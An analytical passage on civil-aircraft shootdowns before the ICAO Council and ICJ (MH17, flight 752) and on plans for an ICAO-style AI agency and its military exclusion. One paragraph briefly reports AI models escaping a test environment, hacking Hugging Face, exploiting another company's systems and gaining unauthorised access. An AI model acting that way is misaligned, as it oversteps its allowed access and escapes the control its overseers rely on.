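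Iran shot down Ukraine International flight 752 a few hours after firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, when it expected the United States to strike back. Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2025) says that Iranian forces misidentified the airliner and fired two missiles without the authorisation that military rules required. It adds that Iran's accident investigation board confirmed this independently, but the board is a state body. The lack of authorisation does not help Iran much in law, because a state is generally responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even when they disobey orders.

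The Azerbaijani airliner was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at drones. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Within days, Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but he did not say who had fired. In July 2025 Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said his government was preparing to go to international courts and was willing to wait ten years, as the MH17 families had. In October Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded a few metres from the aircraft.

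These five cases leave out attacks on suspected drug flights, which some Latin American governments have openly authorised. In 1994 lawyers at the US Justice Department warned that American officials who helped Colombia and Peru shoot down such aircraft might be breaking American criminal law. Congress then passed an exemption. In April 2001 a Peruvian fighter, working with a CIA surveillance crew, fired on a missionary family's light aircraft and killed a woman and her baby. Article 3 bis makes no exception for smugglers. The ban on weapons therefore seems weakest where the aircraft are small and few governments will protest on behalf of the people aboard.

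### How ICAO's Council decides a dispute

Article 84 of the Chicago Convention lets any state involved in a disagreement about the treaty take it to ICAO's Council if negotiation fails. The Council has to act like a court, although its members represent governments and need not be lawyers. Parties to the dispute may not vote.

In the case over flight 752, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom applied to the Council on 8 January 2024, the fourth anniversary of the shootdown. The Council gave Iran twelve weeks to reply and later added three more. In June, Iran filed two objections instead of answering the claim itself. It argued that the four states had never negotiated in good faith, because they insisted that Iran first admit a breach of international law. It also argued that the United Kingdom had not proved that any British nationals were on board. The objections suspended the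 main case, and the two sides exchanged written arguments on them until the end of August.

At the hearing on 17 March 2025, each party had 30 minutes to speak and five for rebuttal. By Iran's account, the Council then held a secret ballot without asking questions or deliberating. It rejected the objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran complains that the Council decided both objections in a single vote, despite concerns from Brazil's representative, and then changed its reasons. The text before the members said that the United Kingdom could bring a claim because it was a state concerned in the disagreement. The certified text that Iran received on 11 April said that the United Kingdom was "specially affected".

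Brazil dissented, doubting that a demand to admit responsibility was compatible with genuine negotiation. The Council had found that further talks had no reasonable prospect of success, but its decision also invited the parties to try again. These complaints come from the losing side, but the two versions of the text that Iran reproduces differ on a point that mattered to the result.

A state that loses can appeal to the ICJ or, if the other side agrees, to an arbitral tribunal. It must notify the Council of the appeal within sixty days of receiving the decision. Before 2025 the ICJ had ruled on such appeals only in 1972 and 2020. The journal article *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) notes that the appeals in both years concerned preliminary objections. The Court upheld the Council's jurisdiction each time. In 1972 it saw little need to examine complaints about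 the Council's procedure, because it could decide for itself whether the Council had jurisdiction.

This approach is harder to apply once the Council has ruled on what happened to an aircraft. If the Council handled the evidence poorly, the Court may have to reassess it, which in the case of MH17 would be more than ten years after the event.

### The MH17 case

On 17 July 2014, a Buk surface-to-air missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur over the Donetsk region, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. The dead came from 17 countries and included 80 children, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026).

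The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated the attack together. In 2016, as AP reported, they concluded that the missile came from separatist-held territory and that the launcher had come from Russia. JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* adds that the investigators identified the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade as the launcher's probable owner. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men to life in prison in their absence. Two of them are Russians, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reports that Russia has refused to extradite them.

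The Dutch court could convict individuals but could not order the Russian state to pay. Australia and the Netherlands took their claim against Russia to ICAO's Council under Article 84 in March 2022. They wanted Russia to assume responsibility and pay damages, according to BSS's *Russia files ICJ appeal over MH17 plane crash ruling* (2025), an AFP story. Russia objected that the Council lacked jurisdiction, but lost that argument in 2023. It withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, so the Council finished the case without it.

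On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council adopted a document giving its reasons on 30 June. News reports tend to date the decision to May, when the outcome became known, while lawyers tend to use the June date because Russia's appeal is against the written decision.

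Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, 80 days after the date on the decision. The appeal may still have been in time, because the sixty-day limit runs from the day a state receives its copy, and Iran had waited 25 days for the copy in its own case. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, Russia mainly argues that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. If that argument fails, Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the treatment of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers.

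On the facts, Russia says that the joint investigation was biased and that Ukraine should have closed its airspace. JURIST reports that Russia also suggests the separatists had captured the Buk launcher from the Ukrainian army. On that account, Russia would agree with the investigators that the separatists had the launcher, and the dispute would be about where it came from and whether Russia is responsible for what they did with it.

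Russia's complaint about bias has some basis. Ukraine was both a member of the investigation and an interested party, and the Council did not carry out its own field investigation. However, the Dutch criminal court tested much of the same evidence at a long trial, and in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. Because these findings draw on much of the same material, they support one another less than independent findings would. They are still much stronger than Russia's alternative accounts, which have changed over the years.

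Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the appeal "deplorable" and again demanded reparations (Australian Aviation, *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*). Russia's foreign ministry said in a statement that appealing did not mean it recognised anything the Council had done (summarised in RBC-Ukraine, *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*).

The case was still before the ICJ in November 2026. In June the Russian foreign ministry's legal director, Maxim Musikhin, told the state news agency РИА Новости that Russia would soon file its main written argument (*Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). Australia and the Netherlands would then reply, and a long oral stage would follow. On 5 November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the case had reached the merits. She counted nine grounds of appeal and described the Council's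 decision as "frozen", according to ПРАЙМ, another state outlet (*Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). Article 86 of the Convention does suspend a decision of this kind until the appeal ends.

Australia and the Netherlands therefore have a finding in their favour that they cannot yet use. The Hague Insider's *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has spent more than €220 million on the disaster and that Russia is delaying the compensation proceedings. If the ICJ upholds the decision, its judgment will be final and binding, and Russia could lose its vote in ICAO if it ignores the judgment. That would be a mild penalty, because Russia already has little influence there. It failed to win a seat on the Council in 2022 and again in 2025. In November 2026 it did not stand, after Ukraine, the United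 States and European states jointly opposed it, according to *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian agency УНН.

### Whether the ban applies in war

Russia's main argument depends on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Russia calls this a military exclusion clause and concludes that neither Article 3 bis nor the Council's power to settle disputes covers an attack during an armed conflict.

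This reading is plausible. Augustin limited his study of shootdowns to peacetime because, as he wrote in 1998, the parties to the Convention need not follow it in war. Article 89 makes no exception for any particular article, and the drafters of Article 3 bis did not change its wording in 1984.

The Council read the two articles together with the UN Charter. In a passage reproduced in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026), it reasoned that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if it uses force in accordance with the Charter, or conducts operations in an armed conflict in accordance with international humanitarian law (the laws of war). On this view, the ban still applies in wartime, but a state has a defence unless its forces broke the laws of war.

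These laws already forbid attacks on civilian aircraft and require commanders to do everything feasible to check what they are shooting at. The Council's reading therefore protects airliners in wartime without forbidding militaries to fight. It also requires an aviation body to judge whether soldiers took enough care in battle, a very different task from its work on airworthiness and crew licensing. Russia denies that the destruction of MH17 broke humanitarian law.

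Pezzano, an Argentine international lawyer, goes further than the Council and argues that a state that starts a war by aggression cannot rely on Article 89 at all. The argument has three steps:

1. The effect of Article 89 is to suspend obligations under the Convention during a war, and "war" today means an armed conflict between states.
2. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codes of international law, has proposed that an aggressor may not suspend a treaty because of the conflict it caused, if it would benefit from doing so.
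3. An exception written into a treaty has the same effect as a suspension, so an aggressor should not benefit from that either.

The third step is the weakest. The Commission was dealing with states that set a treaty aside, whereas a state relying on Article 89 is applying the treaty as written. The Commission's articles are also only a draft. Pezzano accepts that the argument would be hard to use in the MH17 case, because no authoritative body has ruled that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The argument would fit an attack after the February 2022 invasion much better, since the UN General Assembly has condemned that invasion as aggression.

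Pezzano's definition of war is a bigger problem for Russia than the argument about aggression. If Article 89 covers only conflicts between states, Russia can rely on it only if there was one in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The obvious candidate is a conflict between Russia and Ukraine, but Russia denied at the time that it was fighting there. Lawyers may make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, so the ICJ will not reject the appeal just because Russia does. But the Court would have to decide what kind of conflict it was before Article 89 could help Russia.

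The Council's reading is the most persuasive of the three. It gives Article 89 real effect and does not require ICAO to decide who started a war. Russia's reading would remove the protection during conflicts, when airliners most need it because frightened air defence crews are most common then. Iran was expecting an American attack when it shot down flight 752, but it did not include Article 89 among its preliminary objections. It could still raise the point on the merits.

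### A ban on attacks that are mostly mistakes

Of the 806 people who died in the five cases, 802 were on aircraft that the people firing probably did not know were civil or did not mean to hit. Only the Cuban pilots clearly knew they were attacking civil aircraft. The European Court of Human Rights thought the crew that fired at MH17 had most likely mistaken it for a military aircraft. A rule against shooting at civil aircraft cannot directly stop someone who believes the target is military.

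The rule may still have prevented deliberate attacks, and those would not appear in a list of shootdowns. None of the governments in the five cases claimed a right to destroy a passenger airliner. They denied involvement, blamed a mistake or apologised, and Cuba argued about where two light aircraft had been. This suggests that governments regard the ban as binding, or at least regard openly defying it as damaging to themselves. These responses are weak evidence that Article 3 bis changed how governments behave, because the Soviet Union also denied and then excused its attack in 1983, before the article existed.

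The article has made a clearer difference to what happens after an attack. In 1983 South Korea could ask ICAO to investigate and deplore the attack, but no treaty article plainly forbade it. Australia and the Netherlands could use Article 3 bis to seek a binding judgment through the Council. This gives a government that fires by mistake a reason to settle, but it helps only victims whose governments are willing to pursue a case for years.

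Armed forces have much more reason to train crews better and check targets twice if a state breaches Article 3 bis whenever it fires at a civil aircraft in peacetime, even by mistake, than if only knowing attacks count. Iran admits that it shot down flight 752 but denies that it breached the Convention, and the Council has yet to rule on that. The MH17 decision supports the stricter reading if the European court was right that the crew made a mistake, but the ICJ could still overturn the decision.

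Closing the airspace would have done more to protect the passengers than Article 3 bis did. MH17 was cruising at 33,000 feet, and Ukraine had closed its airspace only up to 32,000 feet. Iran let airliners leave Tehran while its air defences were on alert for an American attack, and the flight to Grozny arrived during a drone raid. Article 9 of the Convention allows a state to close its airspace in such conditions but does not require it to. A government that closes its airspace loses overflight fees and admits that it cannot keep flights there safe.

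## Why proposals for an ICAO-style AI agency leave out the military

The International AI Organization (IAIO), the fullest plan for an AI agency modeled on ICAO, would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, left out military AI because they thought governments could regulate companies sooner. They also saw dangers in military AI, and wanted work on governing it to continue in parallel. They wrote that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety.

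Governments have not created the IAIO. The plan called for a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the agency's structure within six months. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which produced a declaration on AI risks but no agency. Almost three years later, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), national leaders were still asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

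### How the IAIO would work

The plan borrows from ICAO and two similar bodies. The International Maritime Organization audits how states supervise shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

The founding states would first agree on minimum standards, mainly for threats to public safety, where their interests overlap most. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each state requires licences by law. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example a trillion trillion (10²⁴) operations. It would tell the regulator in advance about its data, training procedure and hardware, and the developer or an outside body would assess the model's risks. The developer would also need a licence to operate, which would depend on its security and record. Any data centre with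 more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and its operator would have to turn away unlicensed developers and projects and report its chip purchases. These figures were only examples, and Trager and colleagues expected the computation threshold to change as algorithms improved.

The IAIO would then certify states rather than firms. It would check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. A state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, but the state would still impose any penalties. States with leading developers would probably have their own regulators do the inspections, since an international inspector could learn technical secrets that rivals want.

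Certification would matter because it would affect trade. If a carmaker used an AI model trained in a country that the IAIO had refused to certify, certified states would ban imports of the company's cars, even if nobody had found a fault in them. They could also stop selling AI chips to the uncertified country. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, so customs authorities would need better ways to trace which models went into a product.

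In the strongest version, states must adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Governments often leave the burden of punishing a state that breaks an agreement to others, but under this rule a government that wanted to do so would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Such an agreement would be harder to launch, and it could fall apart if one very large market left.

The import ban would do little about military AI, because a defence ministry does not need to sell its models abroad. Chip controls could do more, because a country denied advanced chips over lax civilian regulation would be short of them for its army as well as its companies. But a certified state could buy chips freely and give as many as it liked to its armed forces. The plan would also let the IAIO track who owns AI chips, and according to the proposal, this information might later help with governing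 non-civilian AI.

### Two definitions of civilian AI

The 2023 paper distinguishes civilian from military AI in two ways. Its introduction bases the distinction on "the application context of the technology", which resembles aviation's use test. Its formal definition depends on who built the system, and counts all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as those of the military or intelligence services. The two definitions classify AI differently in some common situations.

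| Situation | By application | By who built it |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a company's general-purpose model | Civilian | Civilian |
| An army uses the same model | Military | Civilian |
| An intelligence agency uses a model it trained itself | Excluded | Excluded |
| A hospital uses a model that a defence ministry trained for military purposes | Civilian | Excluded |
| An army uses a model that a company trained for it under contract | Military | Depends on what "direct authority" means |

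The most important case is an army using a company's model, since the leading models come from companies. If the military exclusion depends on who built the model, the IAIO's standards still apply to the developer and its model, and only the army's own activities are exempt. If the exclusion depends on how the model is used, a government could argue that the version its army uses is entirely outside the IAIO's authority.

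The definition based on who built the system is probably the intended one. It appears twice in the paper, and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, also excludes systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes", which the three expected to need a distinct regulatory approach.

Neither version matches Article 3(b) of the Chicago Convention. The IAIO definition names intelligence services but not police or customs, while Article 3(b) does the reverse. The words "such as" in the IAIO definition also leave its list open, so a government could argue that border surveillance is a sensitive purpose too.

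### The lead of private firms

Trager and colleagues proposed starting with civilian AI partly because companies, not governments, were building the most advanced models. They cited estimates that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American firms invested about $47 billion.

Private spending has grown greatly since. In a July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars. That figure is not directly comparable with the $47 billion, which covered only American firms and was not limited to infrastructure, but it is also far above the roughly $87 billion of private investment in the fifteen leading countries in 2022. Government spending is harder to add up because some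 of it is secret. To match the American ratio of 2022, governments would have had to spend about $30 billion in 2025. Even if they spent $100 billion, firms would have outspent them nearly five to one.

Another reason for leaving out the military was the expectation that serious risks would appear first in civilian AI, which the public record so far supports. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) lists several incidents from companies' own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and in September Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access. The record is biased, though, because a similar accident in a secret military programme might never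 become public.

Private companies' lead in AI is a strong reason to regulate them but a weak reason to exempt their military customers. An army that cannot build a frontier model has to get one from a company, so the further ahead companies are, the more military AI starts out as a commercial product. This favors a definition based on who builds the model, since regulating developers would then cover most military models at their origin. It also makes an exclusion based on how the model is used harder to defend.

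Governments can have substantial control over AI even when private companies develop it. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline to comply with export controls, which the company thought unwarranted. A government with that much power over a developer could also try to influence whom the developer serves.

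### Whether civilian rules are easier to agree

Another argument in the proposal was that civilian regulation was feasible. In 2023 the leading AI states were all discussing domestic rules, and ICAO and its maritime and financial counterparts were models for harmonising them. The European Union passed its AI Act the following year, so domestic regulation was possible in at least one large market.

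International regulation has proved much harder, even when it leaves out the military. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts and no regulatory power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for one annual report from the panel that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United States still objected. According to the Philippine outlet Inquirer, an American representative named Lovelace said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump instead had technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

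Leaving out the military removes one reason for a government to refuse to join, but the United States objected to international authority over AI in general. If it rejects even a panel that only writes reports, it is unlikely to accept an agency that can shut uncertified countries out of markets. Under the plan, a smaller group of states could start the IAIO and use access to their markets to attract others, but the agency would be much weaker without the United States, which has the most important developers.

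### Whether arms control is too slow

The remaining reason was that arms control is difficult, slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not wait for it. The slow progress on autonomous weapons supports this. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 he was still urging governments to start negotiations.

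The comparison with arms control favours civilian regulation less than it seemed to in 2023, since the IAIO does not exist either. The slowness of arms treaties is also a reason to leave out only what such a treaty would have to settle, such as limits on a state's weapons and inspections of its bases. The Chicago Convention does not limit weapons or require inspections of bases, but its due regard duty and Article 3 bis still restrain air forces. The difficulty of arms control does not explain why an AI agency's treaty should lack similar duties.

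### Indirect influence on military AI

Trager and colleagues also expected civilian rules to affect military AI indirectly. Most military technology relies on civilian technology and suppliers, so armies would benefit from companies' safety work for other customers. Civilian standards could become the benchmark for military systems, and regulators could reuse monitoring techniques first tried on companies.

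American military aircraft normally follow ICAO procedures on routine flights, but commanders may depart from them when a mission requires it. Civil standards therefore seem to influence air forces most when following them interferes little with their missions.

The same would probably be true of AI. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to secure its model's weights against theft, test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and train it to refuse requests for cyberattacks. An army that buys the model will probably welcome the security and the test results, but it may want the refusals removed so that it can use the model to attack foreign networks. Retraining the model to remove them could also make the original tests a poor guide to how the army's version behaves. The 2023 paper points out that systems built on top of a large model can transform its capabilities.

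Civilian rules could make military models more reliable and harder to steal, but they would do little to limit how armies use them. Even those benefits depend on armies continuing to buy models from companies. If a defence ministry trained its own base model, civilian standards would affect it only if the ministry chose to adopt them.

### Military exclusions in existing AI law

Governments have already written similar exclusions into AI law. Examples are the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI products and their use in the EU, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature the same year. The UN set up its scientific panel together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all its members.

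| Text | What it leaves out | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems that someone markets or uses only for the listed purposes | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | National defence, entirely | "do not fall within the scope" |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Activities that protect national security, if the state chooses | "shall not be required to apply this Convention" |
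| UN panel and dialogue, draft of July 2025 | All military AI | "limited to the non-military domain" |

The word "exclusively", which the Paris Convention of 1919 also used, keeps the EU AI Act's military exclusion fairly narrow. According to the Act's preamble, a system marketed for both military and civilian purposes has to comply. But the exclusion applies "with or without modification", so an army can use an unmodified civilian product without the Act applying to that use. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act generally does cover police AI, whereas the Chicago Convention excludes police aircraft.

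The Council of Europe leaves out defence without conditions. A state may also leave out its national security activities, but on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. This second exclusion is a little like Article 3(d), because governments escape the detailed rules but still accept a general duty.

The UN's exclusion of military AI broadened as governments negotiated. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The third revision, from June 2025, added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The General Assembly adopted the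 resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Under the July wording, the UN bodies have less freedom than ICAO. ICAO could investigate the Soviet shootdown of KAL 007 because the plane was a civil aircraft, but a panel whose activities "do not refer to" military AI could not examine how an army's model had harmed civilians. The UN deals with military AI separately, and the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, excludes AI "in the civilian domain".

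The European and UN texts define the military exclusion by purpose or field of activity, regardless of who built the system. Governments negotiating an AI agency would probably start from this familiar wording rather than the IAIO's definition, which is based on who built the system. If they did, the agency would have less authority over military models than its designers intended.

### The calls of 2026

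Interest in an international agency revived in September 2026, after the companies' disclosures. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that the state would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The comparison supports treating AI companies more like arms makers, but it does not address how armies use AI.

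On 21 September Støre and Finland's leaders published their call for control of frontier models. The text on the President of Finland's website has 22 signatories, from twenty countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not of the United States or China. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and to independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a "capability threshold".

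The call does not mention military AI. It says that AI must remain under human control and that its development and use must follow international law, which would also apply to military AI. A capability threshold would cover an army's model as well as a company's unless negotiators added an exception. The leaders may have left the question open on purpose, since getting twenty governments to sign a text that settled it would have been much harder.

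Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aviation on 17 September. Lee reports that Teo said thousands of standards for aircraft, airports and airspace give passengers the confidence to fly, and that AI would in time need "similar set-ups". Teo's examples were all civilian, and the practical proposals concerned testing, guidance for companies and international research. Teo asked for safeguards that a country could begin to build without a new agency.

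Guterres has been more direct about military AI. In his July 2026 speech, he acknowledged that the Global Dialogue was about civilian AI and added, "But AI does not respect that line". The same models and chips, he said, had moved onto the battlefield. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for poorer countries. At the summit he also called autonomous weapons "absolutely unacceptable".

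The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua reports that he also warned against connecting AI to nuclear command systems and said the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. But his main legal remedy for military AI was still a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would leave out a great deal, including models that intelligence agencies use to break into foreign networks, which are neither civilian products nor weapons that choose whom to kill. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to link the weapons treaty with the governance of civilian AI.

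Other leaders at the Barbados summit preferred to use market pressure. President Macron argued in a video message that countries should make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which he said 18 heads of state and government had signed. According to allAfrica, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted models to be sold only on the condition that buyers could cut them off in an emergency. Both ideas rely on commercial pressure, as the IAIO does, and would do little to constrain a military that builds its own models.

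### Objections to the ICAO model

Some critics doubt that AI needs a central agency. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the Finnish and Norwegian demand for independent testing but questions the proposed institution. He argues that the internet grew without a single authority, as separate bodies managed technical standards, addresses and domain names. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, companies and universities built their own incident-response teams, which coordinated through a common forum from 1990. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop the same way, with each country testing how models behave in its own languages and institutions.

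Komaitis is right that an agency cannot do much if few people outside the companies can test a frontier model. This is a weaker objection to the ICAO model than to a global overseer, because ICAO leaves licensing and certification to national authorities. Trager and colleagues describe aviation safety as the work of a network of regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports. Komaitis also wants common standards and accreditation for evaluators, which some organisation would have to run. The internet is a weaker example for dealing with those who refuse to cooperate, because response teams share warnings to keep their networks working, whereas a developer racing a rival may prefer not to share what it knows.

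Others want an agency with more authority than ICAO. The 2023 paper mentions an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would cover both civilian and military uses. The paper says this would be desirable but would probably take prolonged effort. It also warns that international inspectors inside the most advanced companies could spread the technology they were supposed to control.

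Trager and colleagues, who designed the IAIO, raise the most serious difficulty with copying ICAO. They observe that the five permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in civil aviation, which made ICAO easier to run, but partly opposed interests in AI. Some governments might use the agency's monitoring to learn what a rival's companies can do. An inspector who tests a company's best model may learn what the country's army will be using next year, whereas an airliner's maintenance records reveal little about the country's fighters. Military rivalry could therefore obstruct the agency's civilian work even if its treaty never mentioned armed forces.

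## Whether frontier models can be sorted into civil and military

An agency with a civil-only mandate must first decide what unit of AI to classify as civil or military. Aviation lawyers rarely face this problem because, although they may argue about the eleven factors, they apply them to one aircraft on one flight. A frontier model has no equally obvious unit, because the same weights can serve thousands of users at once, in different countries and for unrelated purposes.

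### What an agency would class

Negotiators could class the developer, the training run, the weights, a deployment or a single request.

The developer is the easiest to identify, since a company has an address and a national regulator. But a developer may sell to both hospitals and armies. Boeing builds both airliners and military tankers, and the Chicago Convention does not classify Boeing as civil or state.

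A training run is also fairly easy to find, because it occupies a large data centre and uses a lot of power. Its purpose is harder to establish, because a company training a base model is usually trying to make it good at almost everything.

An agency has good reason to care about a model's weights, because much of the danger lies in them. But an army and a hospital may hold identical copies, and the agency could not then tell the military copy from the civil one by examining the files.

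A deployment is the closest equivalent to a flight. It consists of the model's weights and the instructions, databases, computers and users that an operator connects to them, and it normally has a main purpose. Classifying individual requests would be more exact, since a soldier might ask a public chatbot to plan a convoy and then ask it for a recipe, and only the convoy is military business. But somebody would have to read the requests, and a busy model's status would change many times a second.

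A military exclusion would remove more from the agency's authority if it applied to model weights than if it applied to individual deployments. If weights became military as soon as an army used them, the agency would also lose authority over a hospital's copy of the same model. If each deployment were classified separately, the agency would keep its authority over the hospital's use but have none over the army's.

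### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe tried to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these changed over time, so they split them into 29 cases and rated each case on two properties.

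Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. If distinguishability is low, a government can build weapons under civilian cover, and other governments need a lot of information to detect them.

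Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into both military and civilian life. When it is high, an inspector checking one thing will see many others, including secrets unrelated to the agreement.

A technology with low distinguishability and high integration is therefore the hardest to control. States need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would reveal more than the inspected states can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

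| Civil and military uses | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Limits on missiles, at first without inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Aircraft, warships | Many limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some limits, with intrusive inspections of nuclear plants |
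| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost nothing, apart from a biological weapons treaty that states cannot verify well |

American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

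Sorting nuclear plants into civil and military was just as hard, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could let inspectors in without showing them much else.

Vaynman and Volpe rate fixed-wing aircraft high on both properties. Combat aircraft have no civilian equivalent, and even when armed forces start with an airliner they usually modify it heavily, as the US Navy did when it turned the Boeing 737 into a submarine hunter. The rating covers the whole period since 1903, which is hard to reconcile with the Nine Rules, whose drafters had called their task impossible. It also suits fighters much better than transport aircraft, which made many of the disputed flights. But it helps explain why the state aircraft exclusion has caused so little everyday trouble,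 since the military aircraft built to attack are also the easiest to recognise.

In a short list of technologies that are not themselves weapons, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the signs of a system's purpose are deep in its code and because armies and companies will build AI into many other things.

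This forecast relies on the two scholars' own ratings, and they accept that politics also influenced the outcomes. Their theory is also about treaties that limit weapons. An agency with a civil-only mandate would not limit weapons, but it would still face the same two problems. Its inspectors would have to notice when a government had labelled civilian work as military. This is the reverse of the usual cheating in arms control, but detecting it requires the same ability to tell the two apart. The inspectors would also learn about an army's models by examining a company's.

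### Hickey's four stages

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies this theory to general-purpose models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, considers the models highly integrated and argues that how easily their military uses can be told from their civilian ones changes as developers build and deploy them.

The process starts with inputs, meaning data, algorithms and computing power. The huge datasets used in early training reveal little about a model's purpose. Fine-tuning data, the smaller sets that developers later use to adapt the model, reveals more. A collection of labelled satellite images of missile launchers, for example, would strongly suggest a military purpose. Hickey rates algorithms, including the weights, lowest of all because they are secret and fit into fairly small files that are easy to move unnoticed.

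Computing power is the most promising input to monitor. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and satellites and sensors might detect a large training run by its heat and power use. They would not show whom the model was for. Hickey expected military systems to use older, more durable chips, which might help identify military drones, but acknowledged that intelligence analysis and weapons research could run on ordinary chips.

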